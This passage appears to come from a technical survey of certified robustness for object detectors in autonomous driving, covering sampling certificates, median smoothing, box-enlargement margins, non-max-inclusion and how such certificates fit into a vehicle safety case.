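Liu and colleagues tested eight pretrained detectors on 100 images from COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, with 527 labelled objects. They used uniform noise, which changed each pixel value independently by a random amount between −ε and ε. As a check, they tested every object on a million other randomly altered images. The table shows how many objects passed this test at τ = 0.5 and what share of those the method certified.

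| Detector | Passed at 1/255 | Certified share | Passed at 2/255 | Certified share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 374 | 95.7% | 365 | 85.8% |
| YOLOv3-SPP | 364 | 95.6% | 356 | 87.4% |
| YOLOv5m | 354 | 96.0% | 344 | 92.4% |
| YOLOv5x | 387 | 94.8% | 372 | 90.6% |
| YOLOv8m | 376 | 97.3% | 361 | 93.9% |
| YOLOv8x | 385 | 95.1% | 370 | 89.7% |
| YOLO11m | 363 | 95.0% | 346 | 93.1% |
| YOLO11x | 390 | 94.9% | 379 | 85.2% |

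When the radius doubles, only 8 to 17 fewer objects pass. This suggests that the detectors had already missed most of the other objects on the unaltered images. In each test, the method certified at most about five objects that failed the check with a million images. These cases do not necessarily contradict the guarantee, since an object can disappear on a few images in a million and still meet a 2% limit.

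These are standard detectors at full resolution, with ordinary weights and NMS. No deterministic method covered so far has certified anything of comparable size against independent changes to every pixel.

### A simpler test gives the same guarantee

An engineer could get the same guarantee, with the same confidence, using 194 samples instead of 37,000 and no optimisation. They would run the whole detector, including NMS, on 194 randomly altered images and check that it finds the object every time. If the true failure probability were above 2%, the chance of 194 successes in a row would be less than 0.98¹⁹⁴, which is just under 2%.

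With 37,000 successes, this direct test would put an upper limit of about 0.011% on the failure probability, almost 200 times lower than the certificate's limit. With a million successes, the limit would be about four in a million. If "robust" in Liu and colleagues' check means no failure in a million images, the check gives a far stronger guarantee than the method it evaluates, and covers more objects.

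Liu and colleagues say an older sampling method needs more than 11 million samples for the same guarantee. That figure comes from treating the IoU of each of 25,200 candidate boxes as a separate unknown. For one object, only the IoU of the best box of the right class that remains after NMS matters. With a single unknown, the same formula gives 854 samples.

The more elaborate method does provide an extra margin. Its region includes combinations of scores and positions that never occurred in the samples, and a certified object survives all of them except those removed in the refinement. This margin may make the certificates more informative in practice, but it doesn't lower the failure probability in the theorem.

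### Random noise and deliberate attacks

A low failure probability under random noise is weak evidence about the worst image in the set, because random changes mostly cancel. This happened in the earlier example of a neuron with 864 weights, and the effect is far stronger with the street image's 1,228,800 pixel values. If a box's score depends equally on all of them and an attack can lower it from 0.6 to 0.1, the score's standard deviation under uniform noise of the same size is only about 0.00026.

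Liu and colleagues' own experiments support the same conclusion. They compared their IoU bounds with the results of projected gradient descent, a standard white-box attack, at the same radius. At τ = 0.5, the average gap was between 0.42 and 0.53. Because the older sampling method had gaps of 0.47 to 0.62, they treat the smaller gap as a sign of a more accurate bound. But the older method tested a million random images, so its bounds were too high mainly because it missed the much worse images that the attack found. The new bounds are probably also too high, by slightly less.

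The gap was also large on 40 images from the group's autonomous vehicles. It averaged 0.47 for YOLO11x at one third of a grey level, even though every certified object passed the random test. A certificate of this kind therefore offers little protection against an attacker who can alter the image.

Liu and colleagues aim for robustness to realistic disturbances such as sensor noise, and argue that demanding complete robustness often makes a network much less accurate. For that aim, the choice of noise distribution matters most. Independent uniform noise may be a poor model of a dirty lens or a low sun, which change many pixels together. The method works with any distribution an engineer can sample from. They also tried Gaussian noise and salt-and-pepper noise, which changes a few random pixels by the full amount.

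The 2% limit is also lenient for driving. At 30 frames per second, a detector that missed a cyclist in 2% of frames would do so about once every 1.7 seconds. To prove a limit of one in a million with 98% confidence, the direct test would need about 3.9 million successful runs for a single image.

### Are the certificates unsound?

Brückner and colleagues call these certificates unsound, which is true only if a certificate has to cover every image in the perturbation set. Liu and colleagues use a probabilistic definition, under which a certificate is false only if the detector loses the object on more than 2% of random images. The theorem limits the chance of issuing a false certificate to 2% per object. Brückner and colleagues also apply their criticism to small models, but Liu and colleagues describe a deterministic version for those.

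The paper's pseudocode may have a more serious problem. The second condition for a safe box covers every possible rival, but the pseudocode compares a box that certainly has the right class only with rivals whose class is uncertain. If A and B are both certain to be classified as cyclists, it never checks whether B can delete A. It would therefore certify A even when B is shifted by 15 pixels and the cyclist can disappear. If the actual program has the same omission, some certificates could be false even in the probabilistic sense. Few certified objects failed the random check, which suggests that the omission rarely matters under uniform noise, but adding the missing comparisons would remove the doubt.

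### Median smoothing

Random sampling can also give a guarantee against an attacker if the designer changes the detector. In 2020, *Detection as Regression* extended randomized smoothing, a method for image classifiers, to object detectors. A smoothed classifier adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and takes a majority vote. Median smoothing instead takes the median of each box coordinate over the noisy copies. An attacker can choose the image but not the noise that the detector adds afterwards.

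The proof uses a property of Gaussian noise. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise and Φ the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If an event has probability p on noisy copies of the image x, then its probability on noisy copies of any x′ within a Euclidean distance ε is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε/σ).

The tests used ε = 0.36 and σ = 0.25, so ε/σ is 1.44, and Φ(1.44) is about 0.925. Suppose a box's left edge is at or below 206 pixels on 92.5% of the noisy copies of x. On noisy copies of x′, it is then at or below 206 pixels with probability at least Φ(1.44 − 1.44) = 0.5, so its median is at most 206. Similarly, the 7.5th percentile on copies of x gives a lower bound on this median. If the edge's position varies little across most noisy copies, the two bounds are close.

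Averaging the coordinates instead would give a much weaker guarantee, because a few extreme values can shift an average a long way, so the bound depends on the full range of possible values. If an edge can lie anywhere from 0 to 640 pixels and its average position is 320, the corresponding bound for the mean runs from about 48 to 592, even if all the noisy copies agree exactly.

The proof treats the detector as a black box with NMS inside it, so it needs no separate argument about competing boxes. However, each noisy copy produces its own list of boxes, and the method has to match the boxes across lists before it can take a median. Suppose it sorts three boxes by position and the first one is missing from some lists. The other two then move up one place in those lists, and the medians mix coordinates from different objects. To limit this, the method groups boxes by class and by position in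 a 3-by-3 grid, then sorts each group separately. It treats the class as a fifth coordinate and certifies the class only if its upper and lower bounds agree.

The tests used 2,000 noisy copies per image. To allow for sampling error, the upper bound is roughly the 1,900th smallest value instead of the 1,850th. Each bound holds with 99.999% confidence. A box needs ten bounds, so its guarantee holds with at least 99.99% confidence. Random sampling affects only this confidence. If the bounds are correct, they cover every change within the Euclidean radius.

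The table shows the results on 5,000 COCO images at τ = 0.5. Certified average precision is a lower limit on average precision under any permitted attack.

| Base detector | Ordinary precision | Precision after smoothing | Certified precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 48.66% | 31.93% | 4.21% |
| Mask R-CNN | 51.28% | 30.53% | 1.67% |
| Faster R-CNN | 50.47% | 29.89% | 1.54% |

Noise with a standard deviation of 0.25, or about 64 grey levels, makes an image very hard to read, so a separate network removes most of the noise before detection. Without this denoiser, YOLOv3's precision after smoothing falls to 9.49% and its certified precision to 0.44%. Certified precision is also low, at 1.24%, with the denoiser but without grouping the boxes.

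The true robustness may be much higher than 4.21%. An attack on the smoothed YOLOv3 reduced recall, the share of objects found, by only 1.1%, which *Detection as Regression* interprets as a sign that the bound is loose. But the attack took only 20 steps and used five noisy copies to estimate the direction of each step, so a stronger attack might reduce recall further.

The certified changes are small. A Euclidean change of 0.36, spread evenly over the street image, shifts each value by about a twelfth of a grey level. Changing every value by one full grey level would be a Euclidean change of 4.35 and make ε/σ about 17. The percentiles required would then be too extreme to estimate with any feasible number of samples. Liu and colleagues calculate that even an ε/σ of 6 would need about 3.9 billion samples. More noise would lower the ratio but make the objects harder to detect.

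The guarantee applies only to the smoothed detector, so a car would have to run that version on the road. At 2,000 copies per frame and 30 frames per second, the car would have to run the underlying detector 60,000 times a second. The median of 2,000 copies also only estimates the exact median that the proof covers, although a slightly wider pair of percentiles would allow for the difference.

### Later work on smoothing

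Most improvements since 2020 have been for image classifiers. The best results came from using a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise, as the denoiser. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) found that such models misestimate the noise in an image, which makes the classifier less accurate. Training the classifier to tolerate the resulting errors raised certified accuracy on three standard datasets, including ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

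Other groups applied smoothing to different tasks. *Towards Better Certified Segmentation via Diffusion Models* (2023) used a denoiser for segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel and so has no lists of boxes to match. *Stochastic BIQA* (2024) applied median smoothing to networks that rate image quality, and *COMMIT* used smoothing for its multi-sensor detectors.

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with a calculation based on a linear approximation of the network near the image, and certifies classifiers almost ten times as fast. Its certificates are weaker evidence than those obtained by sampling the network itself, unless the calculation bounds the error of that approximation.

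In July 2026, Lébé and colleagues still described certified defences for object detection as being at an early stage. Even if the tenfold speed-up carried over to detectors, median smoothing would take as much computation per frame as about 200 ordinary runs.

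## From a stable box to a safe distance for the vehicle

An IoU above the threshold doesn't show how much room a vehicle should leave around an object. The motion planner, the program that chooses the vehicle's path, receives the detector's final boxes and treats the space outside them as free. If a box covers only part of a parked car, the planner may choose a path through the rest of the car. Some planners therefore keep a fixed distance, called a buffer, around every box. Cheng considers a detector's error acceptable if no part of the real object extends beyond its predicted box by more than this buffer.

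### The critical area

Cheng's safety specification is stricter close to the vehicle than farther away. The critical area is a rectangle of grid cells that starts at the vehicle and extends a set distance ahead and to both sides. A missed object there, or a box of the wrong size, could lead directly to a collision. The detector must therefore find every object in this area and place its box within fixed tolerances. Outside the area, it should perform reasonably well, but a missed object does not violate the specification.

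The detector has a separate head for each zone, and both heads share the frozen backbone. The outer zone keeps the original head and ordinary NMS. The critical area uses the head trained with the robust loss and replaces NMS with non-max-inclusion.

The right size for the area depends mainly on the vehicle's stopping distance. In the KITTI trial the area extended 30 metres ahead, which let Cheng train on a single graphics card with 11 GB of memory. A vehicle that brakes at 8 m/s² after a delay of half a second can stop within 30 metres from about 65 km/h. From 130 km/h it needs about 100 metres, which is beyond PIXOR's 70-metre range.

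### False alarms and needless braking

The specification sets no limit on phantom objects, because Cheng treats them as a performance issue, not a safety issue. A detector that reported a car in every cell would meet the requirement to miss no objects, but the vehicle could never move. The robust loss discourages this by penalising high scores in empty cells.

Braking for nothing can cause a rear-end collision. Cheng weighs this risk against that of missing an object according to the SAE level of automation, a standard scale from 0 to 5. At level 2, the driver supervises the system and can brake for an object the detector missed, so Cheng considers missed objects less critical and false alarms safety-critical. The specification is for level 3 and above, where the system does the driving and a missed object is more dangerous.

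Regulators share this concern about false alarms in driver assistance. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, included tests for false activation in its 2024 rule on automatic emergency braking. Cheng's argument is weaker at higher levels of automation, because it explains why missed objects become more dangerous but not why false alarms become less dangerous. A motorcyclist following the vehicle has just as little time to react to sudden braking whether or not a human is supervising the vehicle.

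A recall by Zoox, Amazon's self-driving company, supports the objection. According to NHTSA's *ADS Software May Cause Unexpected Hard Braking* (2025), it covered 258 vehicles, and the fault could increase the risk of a crash. Claims Journal (2025) reports two rear-end collisions that injured motorcyclists. Zoox describes an April 2024 collision in Las Vegas in which a test vehicle "braked unnecessarily hard for an adjacent bicyclist" and a motorcycle hit it from behind. The cyclist was real, not a phantom detection, but a box that is much too large could also make a planner brake for a cyclist in the next lane, and Cheng's method deliberately enlarges boxes. A specification for a driverless vehicle should therefore also limit needless braking.

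### Lemma 1: from tolerances to metres

A zero loss at a cell means that each of the six box outputs is within its tolerance of the label. Lemma 1 of Cheng's paper converts these tolerances into a margin around the predicted box. Let the predicted box have length l and width w. The labelled box is certain to lie inside it if each end moves outward by more than d + d_l and each side by more than d + d_w, where

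d = √(δ_x² + δ_y²)

d_l = max ½(L cos φ + W sin φ − l)

d_w = max ½(L sin φ + W cos φ − w).

Here δ_x and δ_y are the position tolerances, L and W are the largest true length and width that the size tolerances allow, and the maximum runs over every heading error φ that the sine and cosine tolerances allow.

The proof adds up three kinds of error. The true centre can be off by up to δ_x in one direction and δ_y in the other, so it is at most d away from the predicted centre. Extending all four sides of the predicted box by d covers this shift whichever way the car points.

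The size tolerances apply to logarithms, so they limit the ratio between the true and the predicted size. Because Cheng writes the lemma with powers of ten, a tolerance of 0.01 allows the car to be 2.3% larger than predicted. With natural logarithms, as in the earlier table of PIXOR's outputs, the same tolerance would allow 1%.

A rectangle of length L and width W, rotated by an angle φ, fits inside an unrotated rectangle of length L cos φ + W sin φ and width L sin φ + W cos φ. The predicted box has to grow to that size, with half of the increase on each side.

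Suppose the predicted car is 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide. The tolerances are 0.1 metres for each position output, 0.1 each for the sine and cosine, and 0.01 for each logarithm. The sine and cosine of an angle are the coordinates of a point on a circle of radius 1. If each coordinate can be off by 0.1, the true point is at most 0.1 × √2 = 0.141 away, so the angle is off by at most about 8.1°. The table shows what each error adds to the margin.

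| Error | Margin at each end | Margin on each side |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement | 0.14 m | 0.14 m |
| Size | 0.05 m | 0.02 m |
| Rotation | 0.11 m | 0.32 m |
| Total | 0.30 m | 0.48 m |

The box grows to about 5.1 by 2.8 metres. Rotation accounts for two thirds of the side margin, because a small turn moves the ends of a long car far sideways. A car centred in a 3.5-metre lane has 0.85 metres free on each side, but its enlarged box has only 0.37. Another vehicle can still pass in the next lane, but in a narrow street the same margin could leave no room to pass. With natural logarithms the margins would be 0.27 and 0.46 metres.

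The margin d + d_w has to apply on each side of the box, because the proof halves the difference in size. The lemma's wording, "enlarging the predicted width with d + d_w", could also mean the total increase, but the box would then be only 2.28 metres wide, and a car turned by 8.1° needs 2.47 metres even without any displacement.

The margins are larger than necessary for most cars, because a heading error of 8.1° is possible only if the car points diagonally across the grid. If the predicted heading is straight ahead, the sine tolerance limits the error to 5.7° and the displacement along each axis of the car is at most 0.1 metres, so a side margin of 0.35 metres is enough. Cheng suggests the simpler but less precise option of using one margin for all vehicles, based on an assumed maximum size of 6 by 2.5 metres. With the tolerances above, that would require 0.36 metres at each end and 0.59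 on each side, and a monitor would have to detect predictions of larger vehicles.

The tolerances of 0.01 in the KITTI trial would need margins of only about 8 centimetres, but a detector is much less likely to reach zero loss with tolerances that small. Engineers can provide the margin by enlarging the boxes or by relying on the planner's buffer. Any part of the buffer needed for steering errors is not available for detector errors.

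### Non-max-inclusion

PIXOR's cells are only 40 centimetres wide, so many cells propose a box for the same car. Cheng's replacement for NMS merges these boxes instead of choosing one:

1. Delete every box with a score below τ_s and sort the rest by score.
2. Take the highest-scoring box B off the list and start a group with it.
3. Move every box that has a high IoU with B from the list to the group.
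4. Output one box that contains the whole group.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the list is empty.

If at least one cell on a car has zero loss, its score is at least τ_s, so its box passes step 1, and by Lemma 1 the enlarged box contains the labelled car. The procedure ends only when the list is empty, and a box can leave the list only by joining a group, so the enlarged box must join one. The output for that group contains the enlarged box and therefore the car. If the robust loss is zero, Lemma 2 extends this result to every input whose features stay within ξ of the original features.

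Cheng's paper states that the algorithm never removes a box with a score "smaller than" the threshold, which is a misprint for "larger than". The later paper *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures* (Cheng, Schuster and Burton, 2021) points out that the earlier work contains no logical derivation of how non-max-inclusion contributes to the safety goal. The argument above supplies part of that derivation, but it shows only that the output contains the label, which may be smaller than the car.

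Ordinary NMS can break the guarantee. Suppose a vehicle approaches a parked car with its rear bumper at 0 metres and its front bumper at 4.5 metres. Box A matches the car exactly and has a score of 0.89. Box B, from a neighbouring cell, is the same size but 0.7 metres too far away, and has a score of 0.90. The table shows where each box starts and ends along the road after adding 0.3 metres to each end.

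| Output | Start | End | Part of the car left outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box A | −0.3 m | 4.8 m | none |
| Box B, kept by NMS | 0.4 m | 5.5 m | the rear 0.4 m |
| Merged box | −0.3 m | 5.5 m | none |

The enlarged boxes have an IoU of 0.76, so NMS deletes A and keeps B. The planner then treats the last 40 centimetres of the car as free road. Before enlargement, B has an IoU of 0.73 with the true car, which is enough to count as correct on KITTI. This outcome would satisfy Liu and colleagues' conditions for NMS at τ = 0.7, because they require only that any box able to delete A is accurate.

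If B's cell also had zero loss, B could not be 0.7 metres off, and its enlarged box would contain the car. NMS is therefore harmless if every cell whose box could delete A has zero loss, whereas non-max-inclusion needs only one zero-loss cell on each object. Non-max-inclusion also works with several objects. If the boxes of two cyclists riding side by side overlap strongly, the merged box contains both cyclists, while NMS may delete one of the boxes. But the planner would still receive one wide object instead of two cyclists, which could make their movements harder to predict.

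On KITTI, Cheng had to merge up to 20 boxes per vehicle. The highest-scoring box sometimes had to become 60% wider and 30% longer to contain them all. For a 4.5-by-1.8-metre car, the enlarged box would measure about 5.9 by 2.9 metres. Adding the margins from the worked example would bring it to about 6.5 by 3.8 metres, which is wider than a typical lane.

Some of this growth may come from the prototype, which Cheng calls "admittedly non-optimal". The prototype repeatedly multiplies the width by 1.1 and the length by 1.05 until all the boxes fit. Five steps add 61% to the width and 28% to the length, close to the reported figures. The two dimensions always grow together, so a box that only needs to be longer also becomes wider. Computing the smallest enclosing rectangle would avoid this.

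### Containment and IoU

Cheng and colleagues call a pedestrian detection safe if the predicted box strictly contains the labelled one. This criterion can disagree with IoU even when the errors are large. If a predicted box misses the nearest metre of a 4.5-metre car but is otherwise exact, its IoU is 0.78 and it counts as correct on KITTI. If the box instead extends one metre too far at each end and half a metre too far on each side, its IoU is 0.45 and it counts as a miss, although a planner that avoids the box will not hit the car. Even the enlarged box from the Lemma 1 example, placed perfectly around the car, has an IoU of 0.58.

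Containment has the opposite weakness, since a box around the entire street contains every object in it. A useful requirement therefore combines containment with a limit on the box's size.

For upright boxes, containment is also simpler to certify than IoU. It requires each predicted edge to lie on or outside the corresponding true edge. A verifier can check each edge separately without losing precision, whereas a worst-case IoU computed from separate edge intervals can be too low.

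### Enlarging a box with a known IoU

An existing IoU certificate can also guarantee containment if the detector enlarges its boxes enough. Schuster, Seferis and colleagues (2022), in *Unaligned but Safe*, prove that a predicted box with an IoU of at least τ contains the true one after its width and height grow around its centre by a factor of

k = (2 − τ)/τ.

In the worst case, the predicted box lies inside the true box, flush with one side, and covers only a fraction τ of the true width. If the true width is 1, the predicted half-width is τ/2 and must grow by 1 − τ to reach the far side. The ratio of the new half-width to the old is (2 − τ)/τ.

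Schuster and colleagues compared this factor with the enlargement that YOLOv5s, a small YOLO model, needed on training images from a driving simulator. The table gives their results for the width of cars.

| Minimum IoU | Proven factor | Largest measured | Average measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.00 | 2.26 | 1.08 |
| 0.7 | 1.86 | 1.59 | 1.06 |
| 0.9 | 1.22 | 1.13 | 1.02 |

At τ = 0.5, the cyclist's 40-by-100-pixel box would have to grow to 120 by 300 pixels. A much smaller box is enough if the verifier also has bounds on the box's edges. If each coordinate can be off by up to the 8.1 pixels that the exact IoU bound allows, adding 8.1 pixels to each side ensures containment and enlarges the box to only about 56 by 116 pixels. Engineers who need containment should therefore use the coordinate bounds directly, as Lemma 1 does.

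A planner's buffer can replace part of the enlargement, but only a small part when the IoU is low. For a buffer of 0.5 metres and a car up to 7.43 metres across when seen diagonally, Schuster and colleagues reduce the enlargement factor only from 3 to 2.87. Their formula would require a buffer of 7.43 metres to make enlargement unnecessary. By a more direct argument, half that distance is enough. If the IoU is at least 0.5, the predicted box overlaps at least half the car's width, so at most 3.7 metres of the car can lie outside it, which is still more than a lane's width. At τ = 0.9, the same argument gives 0.74 metres, which a planner could realistically leave.

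### Margins learned from data

Cheng and colleagues propose measuring the enlargement on training images and applying the largest value to every box predicted on the road. In their illustration, the width grows by a factor of 1.9 and the height by 1.2. This gives smaller boxes than a worst-case proof would, but they are large enough only if the training images include errors as large as those on the road.

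Conformal prediction makes this assumption more precise. It measures the required margins on a separate calibration set and selects one that is enough for a chosen share of the objects, with a small correction for the size of the set. If new images come from the same distribution, the margin will be enough at least that often on average. The guarantee does not cover images that an attacker has chosen. *Confident Object Detection via Conformal Prediction and Conformal Risk Control* (2023), which applies the method to railway signals, also limits its box-by-box guarantee to objects that the detector has found. *Statistical Guarantees for Safe 2D Object Detection Post-processing* (Seferis, Burton and colleagues, 2023) extends the approach to missed objects.

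Without such margins, predicted boxes rarely contain the true ones. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) scored runway detectors with a version of mAP that requires the predicted box to contain the true one. Before the boxes were enlarged, two detectors scored 0.77% and 1.31%. A detector with better IoU doesn't necessarily need a smaller margin, according to *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (2025). *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (2026) varies the margin with the detector's estimated uncertainty, so that easy objects don't get larger boxes than they need.

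### The side facing the vehicle

Full containment may be stricter than necessary, because a vehicle approaching a parked car will reach the car's near side first. *USC* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) requires a box to cover the object only as seen from the vehicle. In the camera view, the predicted box must enclose the true one. In the top view, the predicted box's near sides must be no farther from the vehicle than the object's, since a large box that is too far away could otherwise pass the camera test.

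They compared several accuracy measures with collision rates in a simulated car park where a pedestrian crosses in front of an automatically braking vehicle. Across twelve camera-based detectors, each tested in 100 runs, the correlation with the collision rate was 0.699 for mAP and 0.814 for the new coverage score. It was 0.806 for the nuScenes score, an existing measure that combines mAP with errors in position, size and other properties. The average of the coverage and nuScenes scores had a correlation of 0.925. Twelve detectors are too few to rank these measures reliably, especially as ten of them are retrained versions of one model. For a correlation of 0.814, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.45 to 0.95.

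*EC-IoU* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) keeps a single overlap score but gives more weight to the parts of an object closest to the vehicle. Suppose a car 4.5 metres long is centred 10 metres ahead, and the predicted box is off by 0.7 metres along the road. Ordinary IoU is 0.73 whether the box is too close or too far away. With EC-IoU's basic weighting, the score is about 0.76 if the box is too close and 0.70 if it is too far away. This ranks the two errors correctly, but one still cannot tell from a score of 0.70 that the nearest 70 centimetres of the car are outside the box.

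## What certificates contribute to a driving safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular environment. For a self-driving car, the environment is its operational design domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and times of day the manufacturer built it for. The main claim is about the whole vehicle, for example that it hits cyclists less often than some agreed rate. A certificate supports a much narrower claim, about one network's output on images very similar to a given one. According to Volkswagen Group's *Training AI to make autonomous driving reliable in every situation*, a neural network by itself is neither safe nor unsafe, because safety is a property of the system.

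### From one frame to the vehicle

Suppose the car meets the cyclist on a wet day. Let x be the frame that the camera would have recorded with a clean lens, and x′ the frame it did record, with drops on the lens. The certificates that engineers proved in advance help the cyclist if five conditions hold:

1. The drops change the image little enough, and in the right way, for x′ to lie in the perturbation set around x.
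2. The detector is as stable around x as around the images that the engineers certified.
3. The detector's output for x is correct.
4. The proofs are valid and apply to the program that runs in the car.
5. The rest of the vehicle can cope with any detection that the certificate allows.

If all five hold for a frame, the vehicle reacts properly to it. The share of frames that it mishandles is therefore at most

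p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + p₄ + p₅,

where pᵢ is the share of frames for which condition i fails. Even with a flawless verifier, this bound cannot fall below 5% if 5% of frames contain a disturbance outside the perturbation set. The detector may work on many of those frames anyway, but the manufacturer needs other evidence for that, such as road tests.

### Rain, snow and darkness

Per-pixel bounds of one or two grey levels describe mild sensor noise, and weather changes an image far more. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors on clear daytime scenes from the driving dataset BDD100K and tested them, without further training, on fog, rain, snow and night scenes from another dataset, ACDC. The table gives the relative loss of mAP compared with clear BDD100K images. The first four columns of figures average over cars,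 buses, trucks and people.

| Detector | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night | Night, cars only | Night, people only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 0% | 29.4% | 23.5% | 57.5% | 27.6% | 41.5% |
| YOLOv8m | 0.2% | 24.6% | 23.3% | 52.8% | 22.4% | 35.2% |
| YOLO11m | 0% | 24.1% | 24.4% | 53.6% | 21.6% | 34.6% |
| Faster R-CNN | 0% | 19.2% | 16.1% | 50.4% | 25.2% | 36.9% |
| DETR | 3.0% | 35.4% | 24.4% | 62.9% | 34.4% | 49.1% |

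The night average looks worse than the results for cars and people because it gives every class the same weight. The night scenes contain 2,000 cars and 829 people but only 57 buses and 22 trucks, and the detectors did very badly on the buses and trucks. The comparison also mixes the effect of weather with the effect of changing datasets. The losses in fog were tiny, which suggests that changing datasets has little effect by itself, although the fog scenes may be easier for other reasons.

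A larger ε would not solve the problem. A pixel that goes from grey level 120 by day to 20 at night changes by 100 levels, or 0.39 on a 0-to-1 scale. If every pixel can change by that much, the set also contains images in which the cyclist has vanished, because the cyclist and the background can each move 100 levels towards the other. No useful detector could be certified for such a set.

Perturbation sets with one parameter avoid this. *IoUCert* has certified some images for brightness changes of up to 0.5, which is large enough. But darkness also brings headlights, reflections and more sensor noise, which uniformly dimming a daytime image doesn't reproduce. A certificate for night driving needs a model of how darkness changes an image, and only measurements on real roads can show whether that model is accurate.

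### Moving the car ahead

*COMMIT* certifies detectors that combine a camera with a lidar against changes to the scene rather than to the pixels. The car ahead may turn by up to 30° in either direction, or it may stand anywhere between 10 and 15 metres away. Both sensor readings then change together by much more than a pixel bound would allow, although only the angle or the distance varies.

The method is a form of median smoothing, with noise of size σ_x on the image and σ_p on the lidar points. For rotation, it divides the range of angles into steps of 0.1° and runs the detector on 1,000 noisy copies for each step. Let M_x be the largest Euclidean distance between the image at any angle and the image at the nearest grid angle, and let M_p be the same for the lidar points. At every angle, the median confidence is at least the lowest q-quantile found at any grid angle, where

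q = Φ(−√(M_x²/σ_x² + M_p²/σ_p²)).

If M_x is 0.8σ_x and M_p is 0.6σ_p, the square root is 1 and q is Φ(−1), or about 0.16. If the 16th percentile is above 0.8 at every grid angle, the median must then be above 0.8 at all the angles in between. The same calculation gives an interval for each box coordinate, and these intervals give a lower bound on the IoU.

Nobody can compare readings at infinitely many angles, so *COMMIT* measures the distance between the readings at neighbouring grid angles and assumes that no two angles in between give readings that are further apart. *COMMIT* describes this assumption as hard to prove and supports it with plots of simulated images. The plots don't cover lidar, where readings can jump when a beam moves past the edge of a car. Even at their 95% confidence level, the certificates therefore depend on an unproved assumption.

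The tests used 62 scenarios for each change, all from the driving simulator CARLA. The table gives the share of scenarios with a certified confidence of at least 0.8 and the share with a certified IoU of at least 0.5.

| Detector | Sensors | ±20°, confidence | ±20°, IoU | ±30°, confidence | ±30°, IoU | 10–15 m, confidence | 10–15 m, IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonoCon | camera | 75.81% | 0% | 75.81% | 0% | 27.42% | 0% |
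| SECOND | lidar | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CLOCs | both | 50.00% | 69.35% | 50.00% | 53.23% | 61.29% | 48.39% |
| FocalsConv | both | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| MVX-Net | both | 100% | 0% | 99.71% | 0% | 85.48% | 0% |

The 99.71% figure must be an error. No whole number of scenarios out of 62 gives that percentage, and it exceeds the 93.55% that survived an attack on the same smoothed detector.

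The results in *COMMIT* favour one detector that combines sensors, CLOCs, but not sensor fusion in general. The abstract states that certification for combined sensors is "at most 48.39% higher" than for single sensors. This matches the IoU result for CLOCs at 10 to 15 metres, where both single-sensor detectors score 0. The gap is larger at ±25°, where CLOCs reaches 67.74% and the single-sensor detectors again score 0. At ±20°, however, SECOND, which uses lidar alone, has a certified IoU in every scenario, compared with 69.35% for CLOCs. FocalsConv and MVX-Net combine both sensors and never get a certified IoU.

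Some of the zeros probably come from loose bounds. An attack that tried angles in steps of 0.01° never pushed the IoU of the smoothed MVX-Net below 0.5, yet *COMMIT* certified none of the detector's boxes. It bounds the shared volume and the union separately, much like the naive formula for flat boxes, which can make the IoU bound much looser.

A safety case needs confidence and position to hold in the same scenario, but *COMMIT* reports them separately. For CLOCs at ±30°, they hold in 50.00% and 53.23% of scenarios respectively, so both hold together in between 3.23% and 50%. Smoothing also changes how the detector behaves under attack. At ±20°, the original CLOCs kept sufficient confidence in all scenarios, but the smoothed version did so in only half. At ±30°, smoothing raised the share of scenarios with sufficient confidence from 3% to 50%.

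### From certified images to the road

A certificate for a rotating car covers many views, but only at one place on one street. Engineers need statistics to generalize from certified images to the road. If they draw n frames at random from the operational design domain and the verifier certifies all of them, they can be 95% confident that it would fail to certify at most about 3/n of all frames. Getting this share below one in a million requires about three million frames, which could take one machine 28 years at the five minutes per image that Le and Cao allowed. Consecutive frames are nearly identical, so three million frames from a few drives would be much weaker evidence than three million separate scenes.

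*COMMIT* shows how much a sample chosen for convenience can differ from real traffic. All its scenarios and training images come from one simulated town. The MonoCon detector has an average precision of 100% on the simulated data, but 19.03% on real KITTI images of moderate difficulty.

*Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks* notes that a verification result may no longer hold once the car meets new kinds of input or developers fine-tune the network. It explores ways to reuse parts of the old proof, which could save much of the work of verifying the network from scratch after each change.

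### Objects missed from the start

Certified shares usually exclude objects that the detector misses on the unaltered image. The weather study had many such objects. On clear daytime images, YOLO11m, the most accurate of the five detectors, found 75.9% of the cars and 55.2% of the people. Many of the people it missed were probably small or far away. Still, if a verifier certified 90% of the people YOLO11m found, that would be only about half of the people in the images.

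Confidence scores do not reveal such misses. Mahin and colleagues measured calibration error, the average gap between the confidence of the predicted boxes and the share of them that are correct. This measure excludes missed pedestrians because they have no predicted box. For YOLOv8n, calibration error was slightly lower at night (0.014) than on clear days (0.016), even though the detector found only 25% of people at night, compared with 45% on clear days.

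### The verifier and the program in the car

An error in a verifier, such as the faulty output layer in Cheng's code, can invalidate all of its certificates. *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (Singh, Sarita and colleagues, 2025) presents ProveSound, a program that checks a verifier's rules automatically. The developer writes one rule for each operation, stating how the verifier computes the bounds on a neuron from the bounds on its inputs. ProveSound then uses an SMT solver, a program that looks for numbers satisfying a set of formulas, to search for a case in which the inputs are within their bounds and the output is not. If no such case exists, the rule is sound, whatever the structure of the network around it.

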